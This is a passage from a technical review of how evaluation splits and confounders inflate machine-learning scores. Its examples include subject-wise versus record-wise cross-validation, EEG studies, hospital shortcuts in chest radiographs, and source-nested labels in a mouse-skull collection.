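Here β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is an offset that stays the same across all of a person's records, v changes with every record, and ε is an offset that everyone shares. u, v and ε are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Saeb and colleagues fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, varied b and c between 0 and 2, and simulated 4 to 32 people, each with 10 features and 100 records. They measured the true error on ten more simulated people. With few people, raising b alone sharply increased the subject-wise error but did not change the record-wise error. The subject-wise error stayed close to the true error, while the record-wise error was far below it. The gap narrowed in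 larger samples, because people were harder to tell apart, but it did not close.

The formula also gives the best possible accuracy on a single record from a new person, Φ(a√N / √(b² + c²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and N is the number of features. With b = 2 and c = 0.1, this is 0.79, however many people the classifier trains on. But people then differ from one another twenty times as much as one person's records do, so a classifier trained on someone's other records can recognise that person almost every time and score close to 1.00.

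Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 papers that predicted a clinical outcome from several phone or wearable-sensor records per person and described the split clearly enough to classify. Twenty-eight used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with available accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13% for subject-wise splits. The papers covered different diseases and devices, so the difference does not measure the bias in any one of them. Readers do not seem to have discounted results from the easier record-wise test, though, since those papers had a median of 9 citations, compared with 10.5 for the others.

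### Does a subject-wise split break the assumptions?

Max Little, who reviewed that paper for the journal, agreed that the problem exists but rejected subject-wise splitting as the remedy. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), he supposes that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), as standard cross-validation assumes, and that they follow a mixture model. Each record is generated independently by picking a person at random and drawing a measurement from that person's own distribution. One person's records then cluster together but remain independent, and a random split satisfies the i.i.d. assumption. A subject-wise split moves a whole cluster from the training set to the test set, so the two sets have different distributions. The classifier underfits because the training data lack part of the pattern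 it needs, and the estimated error is too high. On this account, the gap between 2% and 7% might arise because the 7% is an overestimate.

He supports this with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he shows, each person's values differed significantly from the training values when that person was held out, while the correlation between one person's successive records averaged only 0.06.

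This evidence fits the other side's model equally well. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, the record-to-record terms are independent, so successive records from one person have no serial correlation either. But two records from the same person share the offset u, which gives them a correlation of b²/(b² + c²) among people with the same diagnosis, or 0.5 when b and c are equal. Measuring correlation around each person's own average misses this because subtracting the average removes the shared offset.

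The two models differ in whether they concern familiar clusters or new ones, the distinction that Rabinowicz and Rosset drew. Little's mixture consists of the people in the study, so random folds give the right answer for it. A diagnostic test is for people outside the study, whose unfamiliar distributions will also make prediction difficult in the clinic. Saeb and colleagues reply that, in a small cohort, a record-wise split would let a classifier appear to diagnose any disease from the length of people's noses.

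The reply doesn't refute Little's other point, that the fault lies in a classifier that has learned a confounder. Changing the split doesn't fix the classifier, and as the age example showed, it doesn't expose every other confounder either. Little suggests running both splits and treating an unexpected gap between their results as a sign that identity is confounding the predictions. This check takes little extra work, and it works whichever model of the data is right.

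Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agrees that a split can measure the effect of a confounder without removing it, and argues that the intended use should determine the split. He adds a variable Z for the person to the average error that cross-validation estimates. If the classifier will diagnose new patients, the error must also be averaged over Z, so each person's data must be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If it will forecast the course of a patient in its training data, the average is conditional on Z, so that patient's earlier measurements go in the training set and the later ones in the test set. By the same reasoning, a tool meant for new hospitals must be tested on held-out hospitals.

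### Shuffling the diagnoses by person

Little also objected that the evidence for identity confounding was indirect, because it rested on differences between error rates and on an artificial simulation. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, answered with a test that works on real data and never uses a subject-wise split:

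1. Split the records at random into a training half and a test half, so that people generally have records in both.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people. All of a person's records take the new diagnosis, in both halves.
3. Train the classifier on the training half with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score its predictions on the test half against the same shuffled diagnoses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (they used 1,000 shuffles) and collect the scores.

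The shuffled diagnoses are unrelated to the disease, so the classifier cannot learn the disease from them. It can still recognise people, because each person keeps the same shuffled diagnosis in training and test. The scores from all the shuffles form a null distribution, and if its centre lies above an AUC of 0.5, the excess comes from recognising people. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real diagnoses is a p-value for the null hypothesis that the classifier has learned to recognise people but nothing about the disease.

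Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a Parkinson's study that collects data through a smartphone app. They first used voice recordings from 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched by age and with at least 100 recordings each. The null distribution centred on an AUC of 0.95, and the score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of it, so the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the 22 voices. In a task where participants tapped on the screen, also with 22 people, the real score fell in the tail of the null distribution, so the classifier had learned something about the disease as well. The null distributions shifted to lower AUCs as the sample grew to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. The larger samples also included people with as few as 10 recordings, who are harder to recognise for that reason alone, so the number of people may not explain the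 whole decline.

Because meaningless labels also produce an AUC of 0.95, underfitting in the subject-wise split cannot be the only explanation of the gap. Chaibub Neto and colleagues concede that their subject-wise classifiers showed signs of underfitting, and say that data from more people would reduce it. The test needs a single label per person, so it does not apply directly to activity recognition or to a disease whose severity changes. With the null distribution at 0.95, there is also hardly any room for a higher score, so a real score in the middle of that distribution doesn't mean that the data hold no information about the disease.

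In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,600 movements in which 20 children with autism and 20 without reached for a bottle. They matched the groups on age, gender, IQ and height. A record-wise split gave an accuracy of 1.00, and so did a classifier trained to identify the individual child. In a permutation test, the record-wise accuracy was not significantly better than the accuracies obtained with shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.17). A subject-wise split gave 0.75, significantly above chance (p = 0.01), so the movements do carry information about autism.

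The underfitting that Little described also appears in the data from the same children. Subject-wise accuracy was at chance with 4 or 10 children in training, reached 0.61 with 20, and was still rising at 39, while record-wise accuracy was already perfect with 4. A subject-wise score from a small study may therefore understate the accuracy a larger study would reach.

Cavallo and colleagues found that using a record-wise split to choose a classifier's settings also produced a worse classifier. When they chose the settings this way and tested the classifier on new children, its accuracy was 0.58, not distinguishable from chance, compared with 0.75 when they chose the settings with a subject-wise split.

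### Over 100,000 EEG models

EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, has the same structure on a larger scale, because researchers cut each recording into hundreds of short windows. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 models, using four neural networks, five kinds of cross-validation and three tasks. In the two diagnostic tasks, three of the networks came close to 100% balanced accuracy when windows from the same person could appear in both the training and evaluation data. When each person's windows all stayed in the same fold, the best network reached a median of 85.4% at telling Parkinson's patients from healthy people, and 58.1% at telling apart people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people, where chance is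 33%.

The gap was much smaller in the third task, which was to tell which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. Each participant performed every kind of movement, so recognising the participant did not reveal the answer.

Del Pup and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison does not by itself show whether one method overstates performance or the other understates it, which was Little's question. In a preliminary analysis, they checked the estimates on additional held-out people and found signs that the window-level scores were too high.

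Some subject-wise scores were also inflated. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the data, and developers usually stop when its error on a validation set no longer falls. Many EEG studies use the held-out people both to decide when to stop and to compute the score. Under this practice, with one person held out at a time, one network reached a median of 90.6% on the Alzheimer's task. When data from a different person determined when to stop, the median fell to about 52%, a relative drop of 42%. Nested cross-validation removes this bias by using different people for stopping and scoring.

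Neighbouring windows may also resemble each other because they are close together in time. To separate the causes, *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) sets out four increasingly difficult splits for a study of 165 patients. The first assigns windows to training and test sets at random. The second uses the same recording for both but leaves a gap between training and test blocks, so that they share no raw signal. The third tests the model on a new recording from a patient in the training set, which is possible for the 54 patients with at least two recordings. The fourth tests it on patients who are not in the training set. A drop in score from one split to the next shows whether the score depended on shared signal, the recording or the patient.

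Shulman made a similar comparison on the drone radio recordings, in which two receivers recorded each flight simultaneously. The macro-F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.53 when he kept each receiver's file in a single fold, and stayed at about 0.52 when he also kept the two files of a flight in the same fold. Nearly all of the inflation came from splitting segments of the same file across folds.

Subject-wise evaluation gives less precise estimates because the sample size is the number of people rather than the number of records. According to a review cited in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), the median smartphone study of this kind has 52 participants. If a classifier makes one diagnosis per participant and gets 75% right, the standard error is 0.06 and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.63 to 0.87. Collecting thousands of records from the same participants would not narrow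 this interval much.

### Which classifiers gain from a record-wise split

If record-wise splits inflated every classifier equally, they would still identify the best one. Shulman's theory gives a reason to doubt this. Cover's theorem, which he used to explain how a classifier memorises recordings, concerns N points in p dimensions and the share of all two-way labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce:

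C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to p − 1.

The share of labellings that the boundary can fit is 1 as long as N is no larger than p, one half at N = 2p, and soon close to zero beyond that. As long as the boundary can fit any labelling, the overstatement can approach 1 minus the best accuracy possible on new recordings, so it can be larger on harder tasks. A linear classifier can no longer fit every labelling as the number of people grows, but a method such as nearest neighbours can still memorise the labels.

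One example is a dataset of 623 sideways hops by 72 people recovering from knee surgery. In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026) compared ten classifiers that used the same ten features to predict whether each person was afraid of another injury. The table gives the accuracy of six of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Ten-fold, hops split at random | One participant held out at a time |
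|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

If each participant were a single point in the ten dimensions, a flat boundary would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reproducing a random labelling of 72 of them. The two linear methods gained only six or seven points from the random split, while the flexible ones gained between 17 and 25. In the middle column, extra trees (a relative of the random forest) beats logistic regression by 21 points, but the difference on new people is 2. Even the scores in the last column may be slightly high, because Karbalaie and colleagues ranked the features on the pooled data before splitting it.

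*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of classifiers for tabular data, found the same on two of its grouped data sets. It compares model rankings under random and group-held-out splits using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Tau was 0.60 for one data set and 0.49 for the other, so roughly a fifth and a quarter of the pairs, respectively, changed order. On the first, almost every model had an error near zero under random splits, so there was little difference to rank them by. Two data sets are too few to say how often this happens. The benchmark also tested using random splits only for tuning and the proper split for the final test. The order of the models hardly changed, but performance was worse on average, as with the children's movements.

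### How common the practice still is

Record-wise evaluation has continued despite the warnings of 2017 and 2019. Del Pup and colleagues cite a review of 63 deep-learning studies on EEG in which only 27% clearly avoided putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, a review of studies that used a single dementia data set, places 22 of 46 in its lowest class of validity, often because they ran k-fold cross-validation on windows. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection*, a review of detection from handwriting and drawing, only four studies explicitly reported a subject-wise split. The problem also affects predictions of continuous values. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, a large study with negative results, reports that record-wise validation inflated its models' performance,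 and that the correlation with true blood pressure was lower when it kept each person's records together.

Leakage in a standard benchmark affects everyone who uses its supplied split. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of all 128 data sets in the UCR archive, the usual benchmark for classifying time series. They found leakage between the supplied training and test sets in 41. In 17 of these, some test series are exact copies of training series, and in one data set on power consumption the copies make up 37% of the test set. In the other 24, the split doesn't properly account for which person or other source each recording came from. The information needed to check is missing for 65 data sets, so 41 is a lower bound.

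The title refers to an experiment on whether airway pressure reveals bleeding in pigs. The archive turned it into a task of identifying which of 52 pigs produced a trace, so the pig's identity, a nuisance variable in the original experiment, became the label. A subject-wise split would make that task impossible, because the test pigs would be absent from the training data. Swelam and colleagues therefore hold that a task that classifies new subjects must be tested on held-out subjects, and a task that re-identifies known subjects must be tested on new recordings of them. Data sets in the archive break both rules. One data set of hand movements has the same five people in training and test, and another, used to identify which of the five made a movement, takes both sets from a single session per person.

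### When a model may train on a person's own past

The second rule also suits personal models, which are trained on one user to serve that user. For example, someone who controls a computer through EEG may spend an hour calibrating a system that will work only for them. Baygin and colleagues accept training on a person's earlier EEG windows if the model will be applied to that person's later ones. Del Pup and colleagues likewise allow analysis within one person for brain-computer interfaces, but not for diagnosis.

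A random split is still wrong when a model will predict a patient's future from their own past recordings, because it lets the model train on the future. Suppose a patient with depression records their mood and movement every day for 30 days. A random split may train on days 15 and 17 and test on day 16, which the neighbouring days almost determine if mood changes slowly. Training on days 1 to 20 and testing on days 21 to 30 matches how the patient would use the model. Saeb and colleagues make this point about prognosis, where a record-wise split would let the model detect a disease from later knowledge of the patient's state. *Beyond IID* gives a similar example from finance, where an analyst who looks for fraud among past transactions may split at random, but one who screens new transactions has to test on later ones.

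The label also has to be able to change over time. A chronic disease like Parkinson's gives a person the same label every day, so a personal classifier could score 100% by repeating the diagnosis already in the patient's file. The useful comparison is with the group-only baseline, which here repeats each person's last known label. If the product will also take on new users, their first days need a separate subject-wise score, since the model has none of their data to learn from.

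## Chest radiographs: hospitals and image files as shortcuts

A subject-wise split stops a classifier from scoring higher by recognising patients, but different patients can still share a hospital, scanner or image archive. These leave traces in the images, which researchers have studied most closely in chest radiographs. Several hospitals have published collections of 100,000 or more radiographs, and developers often merge them to get enough data.

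### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept each patient's images in the same data split and used 3,807 radiographs from Indiana University's patient network only for testing. The network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. The network trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana.

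Training on both hospitals together gave an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two. Yet the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled figure is higher than either of its parts because an AUC also compares positives from one hospital with negatives from the other. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. If p is the share of all positives that come from Mount Sinai and q the share of all negatives, then ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives

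AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

In the full data p is 0.915 and q is 0.201, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this baseline on their test patients. With these values of p and q, three quarters of all positive–negative pairs contain one patient from each hospital. To reach an AUC of 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, the same share that ranking by hospital alone gets right.

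Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each radiograph came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. A metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right was a strong cue. Cropping the corners would not have helped much, though, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

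To test whether pneumonia networks use the hospital as a shortcut, the team built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
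| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC matches the Indiana AUC only when the rates are equal. Every imbalance raises the internal AUC and lowers the external one, so a developer who trusted the internal AUC would pick the worst classifier in the table. The order of the Indiana scores is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 positive images and the intervals extend about 0.09 on each side.

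The problem can also occur within one hospital. Another network separated portable radiographs taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in the images only when they looked through them by hand.

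### COVID-19 images with one source per label

In 2020 many teams published networks that detected COVID-19 in radiographs, usually with positives from one collection and negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using negatives from the NIH and positives from an online collection of 408 images, most of them cropped from scientific publications. For comparison, they assembled a second data set from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to be less confounded. Its positives and negatives also came from separate collections, but the same research team compiled both.

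DeGrave and colleagues kept all of a patient's radiographs in the same fold, but performance still dropped on data from another source. Models trained on the first data set had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that set and 0.76 on the Spanish data. Models trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first data set. The margin over chance (an AUC of 0.5) shrank by about half in the first comparison and about 60% in the second.

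They then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, including logistic regression, had the same gap. Images chosen for publication might also show more obvious disease than images from patients who merely tested positive, but the gap remained when they restricted the Spanish positives to radiographs where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Editing the images gave more direct evidence. In one pair of radiographs, one positive and one negative, swapping the left/right markers raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to an even chance. The swap lowered the log odds for the positive image from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 0.99. Both shifts were far larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The marker therefore strongly influenced the network but was not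 its only cue.

### Traces in other collections

Later work found such traces in many places, with some exceptions. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. The classifiers found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positives and negatives of COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out those two shortcuts in the three collections, but not others such as markers or patient positioning.

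Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier that identified almost perfectly which of four large public collections an image came from. They had used only images from a single viewing angle, to remove one known difference between hospitals. All seven network architectures performed worse when tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compares how 18 general-purpose medical models, of the kind developers now build on, represent the same radiographs. The source collection alone explains 48% of the variation in the models' agreement from image to image, while the 14 medical findings explain 10%.

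Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to correct a score for such traces without external data:

1. Train and test the model as usual, and record its AUC.
2. Shuffle the pixels within every image at random. This destroys the anatomy and leaves only the distribution of brightness.
3. Train and test the same kind of model on the shuffled images.
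4. Subtract the shuffled AUC from the ordinary one and add 0.5.

On a large collection from a Boston hospital, the ordinary AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63, which gave an estimated external AUC of about 0.73. The model scored 0.73 on images from Stanford and 0.76 on images from the NIH. For a COVID-19 collection, the ordinary AUC was 0.99, the estimate 0.68 and the external AUC 0.64. Across 13 data sets, including heart traces, lung sounds and clinical notes, internal AUCs averaged 0.20 above external ones, and the estimates averaged 0.04 below them.

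The averages include cases where the correction failed. A model trained at Stanford lost only 0.02 to 0.03 at other hospitals, and the correction made its estimate worse. The correction also assumes that brightness carries no medical information, which may not hold, because fluid in the chest turns part of the image white. But models trained on shuffled chest images scored between 0.45 and 0.53 at other hospitals, so what they had learned from brightness was mostly specific to the hospital where they were trained. Shuffling also destroys corner tokens and chest drains, so the method can't measure how much a model relies on them.

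### A diagnosis from the image file

Hospital names and scanner types appear in some records, but *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) found a confounder that appears in none. The paper examined a widely used set of children's chest radiographs labelled normal or pneumonia. Kermany and colleagues released the set in 2018 with 5,216 training, 16 validation and 624 test images.

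They trained gradient-boosted decision trees (a sequence of small trees, each correcting the last) on the properties of the image file alone, with no pixel values. The properties were pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, image mode and JPEG quantisation tables, which set how coarsely compression rounds off detail. In five-fold cross-validation inside the training pool, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992. When trained on that pool and tested on the official test images, it reached 0.496, which is no better than chance. The two classes must have been stored or processed differently in the training pool, in a way that does not carry over to the test images.

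In a second experiment, Vangala and colleagues compared the images themselves. They passed them through a pre-trained network, ResNet-50, and trained a logistic regression on its features to tell images in the training pool from official test images. If the two sets were random draws from the same source, the AUC would be about 0.5. It was 0.697 for all images, 0.898 for normal ones and 0.664 for pneumonia. When they shuffled the partition labels, it was 0.503. The same test gave 0.542 between the training and validation sets they had made for their own experiments by splitting the training pool so that no patient was in both.

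They also checked for copied images, which can produce odd differences between training and test scores. They compared pixels and found no test image that correlated at 0.98 or more with an image in the training pool. At 0.95, 14 of the 624 test images were possible matches. Any copies would have made the official test easier, so they could not explain a fall to chance.

The cause is unknown because the released data contain no information on how the images were acquired or selected. A different scanner, a later collection period or other export software for the normal images could each explain it. The experiment also does not prove that a neural network trained on the radiographs uses the shortcut. The best-ranking network, a vision transformer, had an AUC of 0.974 on the official test, so it had learned something that transfers to it.

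At the threshold chosen on validation data, the network recognised 99.6% of the pneumonia cases but only 62.6% of the normal ones. The other seven pre-trained networks were just as lopsided, and normal images are the class that differs most between the two partitions. The networks may have learned what a normal image looks like in the training pool, but a threshold that was too low for the new images would produce the same errors. Setting the threshold so that the share of predicted positives matched an assumed prevalence raised the average balanced accuracy from 0.787 to 0.863, so much of the loss came from the threshold.

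### Patient folds and pooled splits

Vangala and colleagues do not state whether the file-only folds kept each child's images together, so some of the 0.992 may come from recognising children. Splitting by patient would remove only that part. If normal and pneumonia radiographs in the pool have different kinds of file, a radiograph from a new child will still have the kind that goes with its diagnosis. Instrument brands had the same effect in the twenty-laboratory example. Here the group that matters is the processing route, and analysts can hold out a route only if they know which images took it. The 0.542 is consistent with this, because the same shortcuts will work on a patient-disjoint validation set that looks almost exactly like the training set.

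The official split exposed the problem only because its test images were different. Some studies have pooled the released partitions and divided them again at random. Vangala and colleagues cite one that reports an accuracy of 0.937 after pooling and another that reports 0.988 in pooled cross-validation. Their own vision transformer reached 0.858 on the official test. The models and thresholds differ, so these gaps don't measure the bias.

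The released split gives two contradictory scores, but pooling the data hides the failure because the official test images are only 624 of 5,856, or 11%. If the file-only model scored 0.992 on the other 89% and at chance on these, its pooled score would still be about 0.94. It would probably score higher, because each round of five-fold cross-validation would include about 500 of the official test images in the training data, and the model could learn how their files look too.

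### Balanced and inverted test sets

An analyst who knows the confounder can remove or reverse its association with the label in the test data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, did both for a network that detects pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in the Stanford collection. The confounder was the patient's sex, and they selected training images so that 95% showed either men with effusion or women without it. They then used three test sets: the collection's original test set, one with no association between sex and effusion, and an *inverted* set in which 95% of the images showed either women with effusion or men without it.

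| Training method | Original | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalanced, with distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The scores are AUCs. Rebalancing repeats images with rare combinations of sex and effusion until the two are no longer associated in the training data. The adversarial method penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the patient's sex from its features. The last method uses distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, to keep the features for effusion separate from those for sex.

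On the first two test sets, the ordinary network looks like a mediocre classifier that doesn't use a shortcut. The inverted set shows how much it relied on sex. Pairs of a woman with effusion and a man without expose this reliance, and they make up a quarter of the positive–negative pairs in the balanced set and about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) in the inverted one. In the two-laboratory example, the laboratory rule would fall to 0.10 on a fully mirrored sample, while the real feature would still score 0.70.

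An inverted score such as 0.46 can help detect reliance on a confounder, but it does not predict performance at any hospital, because no hospital has a patient mix like that of the inverted set. The test also needs examples of the rare combinations, which the COVID-19 collections lacked, and it covers only the confounder that the analyst thought of. Müller and Berens note that a network may switch to another shortcut once the first is removed. They also found that the benefit of mitigation depends on how strongly the confounder is associated with the label. With handwritten digits, where line thickness was the confounder, mitigation did not help substantially until the association in training exceeded 85%. This resembles the gene-expression simulation, where intermediate confounding was harmless. With the Stanford radiographs, several methods already helped at 70%.

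### Testing at other hospitals

An external test can reveal a problem without researchers first listing possible confounders. Both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 networks looked sound until researchers tested them on images from elsewhere. But a drop in score does not identify its cause. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two data sets from the same institution that overlapped in time. Its AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other, a gap that a change of hospital cannot explain. Labelling standards can also differ. At Mount Sinai, the software that read the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a report raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Zech and colleagues add that an external score may be higher than the internal one,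 for example if a physician hand-picked clear cases for the external set. DeGrave and colleagues could attribute the drop to shortcuts only after further experiments had excluded other explanations.

The result of an external test also depends on which hospital is chosen. The network trained at the NIH scored significantly lower at Mount Sinai than it did internally, but not in Indiana (p = 0.58). Indiana had only 39 positives, so the 95% interval for the score there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which includes both the internal score of 0.750 and the Mount Sinai score of 0.695. A test in Indiana was therefore unlikely to detect a drop as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

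Merging several external hospitals into a single test set gives more positive cases but can reintroduce the confounder. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, but 0.862 on the two test sets combined. Reporting the AUC for each hospital separately avoids this problem. Pooling hospitals for training may still help. The jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, 0.815, though the intervals overlap. Its 0.931 would still have been a poor forecast of that result.

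Some shortcuts are present in the external data too, so they also raise the external test score. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks reached AUCs of about 0.95 or higher when tested on the other of their two data sets. If COVID-19 patients were more often men in both data sets, a classifier that had learned to recognise men would do well on both. Part of the external AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts.

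Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP (2026)* calls the drain a typical shortcut in classifiers for that condition. A network that relies on drains would pass an external test at any hospital that treats its patients the same way. In an emergency department, it would miss the patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A balanced evaluation would reveal this by scoring the network on collapsed lungs without a drain.

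Adding external sites cannot fix training data in which each source supplies only one label. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating institution collect both positive and negative cases, according to *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021), a *Physics World* report on the published version of the COVID-19 study. Janizek says that changing the architecture had a limited effect on their results, while collecting better data had a very large one.

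## Labels that occur in only one group: mouse skulls and blocked EEG

In the first COVID-19 collections, each diagnosis came from its own archive. Collections that pool many studies often have the same structure with far more labels, because a laboratory that works on one mutation may contribute the only samples of it. In the notation of the two-laboratory example, S(y, g) is then above zero for only one group g per label y. Every split of the data either holds that group out, which leaves no training examples of the label, or keeps it in the training data, which lets the classifier predict the label by recognising the group.

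Write g(y) for the one group that supplied label y. For a sample with features x,

P(y | x) = P(g(y) | x) · P(y | x, g(y)).

The first factor is the probability that the sample comes from that group, and the second is the probability of the label given the group. If the group supplied only one label, the second factor is always 1, so a classifier that recognises the group gets the label right without having learned anything about the label. If the group supplied several labels, comparing its samples with each other tests only the second factor.

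### Skull scans from 23 studies

Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, examined this structure in MusMorph, a public collection of three-dimensional X-ray scans of mice. Its adult pool holds 5,814 skulls from 23 studies. They trained two neural networks on the scans alone. The first separated mutants from controls, using 3,124 of the skulls, and the second assigned each of 908 mutants to one of 16 gene labels. For both, they drew the test skulls at random from the same pool as the training skulls. A single random split like this estimates performance on the same population as k-fold cross-validation does.

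The first network had an accuracy of 0.872 and an AUC of 0.927 on 422 test skulls, half of them controls. The second network assigned the correct gene to 112 of 132 test mutants, an accuracy of 0.848. Random guessing among the 16 labels would give an accuracy of about 0.06.

Each of the 16 gene labels comes from only one study. Six studies contributed a single label each, a study of the Sprouty genes ("Spry") contributed three, and a study of regulatory DNA ("Enhancer") contributed seven. Knowing the study cuts the uncertainty about the gene label by 69%, from 3.86 bits to 1.21. A logistic regression trained without any skull data, using only study, strain, sex, life phase, treatment and zygosity (whether a mouse carries one or two mutated copies), reached an accuracy of 0.720. Always predicting the most common label for the mouse's study and strain gave 0.712.

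Controls and mutants are less strictly separated by study. Four studies that survey natural variation between mouse strains contributed only controls, and some other studies contributed only mutants. The rest contributed both, with about four mutants for each control. A classifier given only the name of the study had a balanced accuracy of 0.874, as good as the network's.

The network's score should be compared with these group-only baselines rather than with chance. For the gene labels, that means comparing 0.848 with 0.720. The 13-point difference may not all come from anatomy, because a scan may also carry traces of the litter or the scanning session, which MusMorph doesn't record. As in the two-laboratory example, the baselines also don't show whether the network relied on the study at all. Its errors give more information about that.

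### Where the networks went wrong

The first network misclassified 43 controls as mutants and 11 mutants as controls. It misclassified only 4% of the controls from the strain surveys (7 of 158), but 68% of the controls from studies that also contributed mutants (36 of 53). The misclassified controls from those studies included every one with a background derived from C57BL/6J, a standard laboratory strain. In the training data, mice with this background come almost entirely from the studies that supplied the mutants.

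Schuler and Schuler then scored the network separately on the nine studies with both classes in the test set.

| Test skulls | Number | Controls recognised | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 422 | 80% | 0.927 |
| From the nine studies with both classes | 216 | 32% | 0.729 |
| From studies with one class | 206 | 96% | 0.992 |

The low score in the second row, 0.729, has little effect on the overall AUC in the first. The nine studies supplied 163 of the 211 mutants but 53 of the 211 controls, so only 19% of the mutant–control pairs behind the overall AUC consist of two skulls from these studies. Even the 0.729 is not a within-study score, because most of the pairs behind it combine skulls from different studies.

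The gene network predicted a label from the correct study for 130 of the 132 mice. In 18 of its 20 errors, it predicted another gene from the same study and strain. If the errors had been spread at random over the other 15 labels, about two would have matched the study and strain. Eight of the 120 possible pairs of labels share a study and strain. The network confused all eight at least once, but only two of the other 112 pairs.

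### Errors that look like biology

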